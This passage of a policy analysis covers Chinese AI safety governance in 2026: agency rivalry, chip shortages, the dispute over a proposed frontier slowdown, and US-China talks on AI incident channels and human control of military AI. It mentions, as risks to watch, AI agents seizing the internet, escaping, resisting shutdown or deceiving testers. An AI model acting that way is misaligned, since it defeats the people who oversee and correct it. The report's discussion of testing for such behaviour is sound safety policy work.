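Rivalry between agencies is harder to document. The cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning agency share responsibility for AI policy. Several groups wanted to become China's safety institute in 2024, but the government backed a network that favoured none of them and has no known power to test a company's model. This is the clearest case where competition seems to have weakened the result.

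A report from July 2026 may point to another disagreement. Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to stop releasing open weights. He thought the laboratories might not have heard yet, officials might disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction might be narrower than it sounded.

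Of the suggested obstacles, rivalry between agencies has the weakest evidence. No published record shows one agency blocking another's proposal on loss of control, and three agencies jointly issued the May 2026 policy on AI agents. Triolo regards the overlap between agencies as China's usual way of governing strategic technology. He sees a useful division of labour, in which Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure and institutions in Beijing work out which risks to test for. Overlap can also help experts, because they can take an idea to another ministry if the first ignores it.

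Chinese companies are short of computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that companies still trained their best models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. According to Chan, the shortage is one reason Chinese companies think runaway progress is far off.

Several developers told Graylin that laboratories short of chips will test less thoroughly, and that the United States would make more computing power available if it really cared about safety. A chip shortage may limit the largest tests, but a company that uses 1 per cent of its computing power for safety can double that by reallocating another 1 per cent, however many chips it has. Companies have also published few results from tests for toxic language, which need very little computing power. Graylin found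 that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority, which explains the scarcity of published results better than the chip shortage does.

The developers' argument also shows how readily people in China connect American talk of safety with American restrictions. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep an agreement. In September 2026, an essay by an American executive gave them new reason for suspicion.

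### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call to slow down. Amodei warned that swarms of agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six months to a year if developers did not slow down, The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. He wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

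The restrictions were part of Amodei's plan for safety. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. A six-month lead would let American companies slow down by up to six months, and anything that set China back would give them more time. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". A Chinese official could accept everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still notice that his plan relied on keeping China behind to give the United States time to be cautious.

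Chinese state media responded at once. On Sunday the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On Monday a China Daily editorial called the American executives' calls a "coordinated play" to preserve dominance and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". When a reporter asked about the essay that day, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

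Guo sounded quite different on Tuesday, when reporters asked him about American researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. According to PTI, he said that the speed of AI development made it more important to keep AI on a positive course, to calibrate regulation, and "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He also cited TC260's Framework 3.0, released the day before.

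The two answers are consistent, because one question was about a plan to curb China and the other was about a danger. On Tuesday, Guo also made the same points in the same order as Xi had in his Shanghai speech two months earlier, so he was repeating an established position. The framework had a long list of contributing organisations, so it cannot have been a reply to an essay published only two days before. Officials already had a policy on loss of control, and they kept it despite their anger at Anthropic.

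The state media were right that Amodei's plan included measures to hold China back. They had much weaker grounds for calling safety a pretext, since someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and a Chinese lead would write much the same essay. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article from that Wednesday, reports Chinese experts' view that Americans who want a slowdown and those who reject one are both trying to contain China. If both positions count as containment, nothing an American says about the pace of AI could be evidence against that view. President Trump, meanwhile, was calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that would help China.

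The Global Times acknowledged the danger, arguing that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". This argument for including China persuades only readers who take those risks seriously.

Outside the official media, the response was calmer. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their American counterparts. Chan's explanation is that people who think the crisis is far away have little reason to slow down now. China relies on developers' duties, official standards and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI companies. Suspicion of American motives made a joint slowdown less likely that month, but it had no visible effect on China's own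 guidance.

### What the talks with Washington produced

The dispute broke out shortly before a summit. American and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI.

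By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A week after Guo's "fearmongering" remark, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the Washington summit that followed, China and the United States agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

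The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Six days after he spoke, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

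Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xue's committee had used that phrase for ordinary products in 2021.

The next day, Bessent announced a more specific result. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his account of an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The Chinese account mentioned human control of AI in general and set no limits on military systems. Nobody explained what a person would have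 to approve. If approving the operation as a whole is enough, a commander could let software choose thousands of individual targets.

News reports up to early December do not appear to mention a separate session of the promised dialogue. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far the talks have produced a warning channel and a plan to compare testing methods, but no published account links the talks to a new duty for Chinese developers.

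Each side still wants safety on terms that suit it. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan says Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Chinese developers ask for more chips in the name of better testing. Sheehan had warned in July against this kind of bargain, arguing that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

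He prefers what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and the two exchange testing methods that improve safety much more than capability. Neither has to trust the other. If an American official asks how a Chinese laboratory tests whether a model resists shutdown, a few follow-up questions will usually show whether anyone there has seriously tried to test it, though they would not prove that the laboratory acts on the results.

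### Is the concern gaining ground?

Sheehan has argued since 2024 that safety is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, although he says it remains tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Graylin left the Shanghai conference of July 2026 expecting proposals about loss of control to gain little support. Triolo, who also attended, was impressed by how far Chinese thinking had moved in a year. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

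Sheehan and Graylin were partly describing different things. Sheehan may be right that concern was growing and Graylin that it still ranked well below content control, since it could have grown quickly from a low starting point. Graylin and Triolo also had different sources. Graylin relied on contacts close to the regulators and in the laboratories, while much of Triolo's evidence came from safety institutions, where people are likely to be worried. Graylin did note that some of these institutions were paying more attention to loss of control.

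Decisions that required somebody to spend money or time would be better evidence than more speeches. Both sides already accept that Xi has spoken about control, so another speech would not settle their disagreement.

| What to watch | If concern is gaining ground | If it gets little traction |
|---|---|---|
| The mandatory standard for agents | Developers must test for escape and resistance to shutdown, including before release | The standard covers only data leaks and permissions in public products |
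| Approval of new models | The CAC holds one back because it deceives testers or resists shutdown | The CAC holds models back only over content and familiar harms |
| An escape by a Chinese company's agent | Officials investigate it and publish enough for other developers to learn from | Officials treat it as an ordinary hacking case or keep it quiet |
| Testing bodies | One of them gets staff, money and the right to examine unreleased models | They continue to depend on the companies' consent |
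| CAICT's next ranking of risks | Loss of control rises above medium-low priority | It stays where it was in 2025 |

Some of these signs could be misleading. A standard might include a shutdown test only because customers want reliable agents, and CAICT can change its ranking without anyone having to give anything up. A delayed release would be the most informative sign, because the government showed in 2023 that it will make companies wait for months when it cares enough about a risk. But the CAC could also delay a model privately, so for outsiders the absence of known delays is weaker evidence than a single public delay would be.
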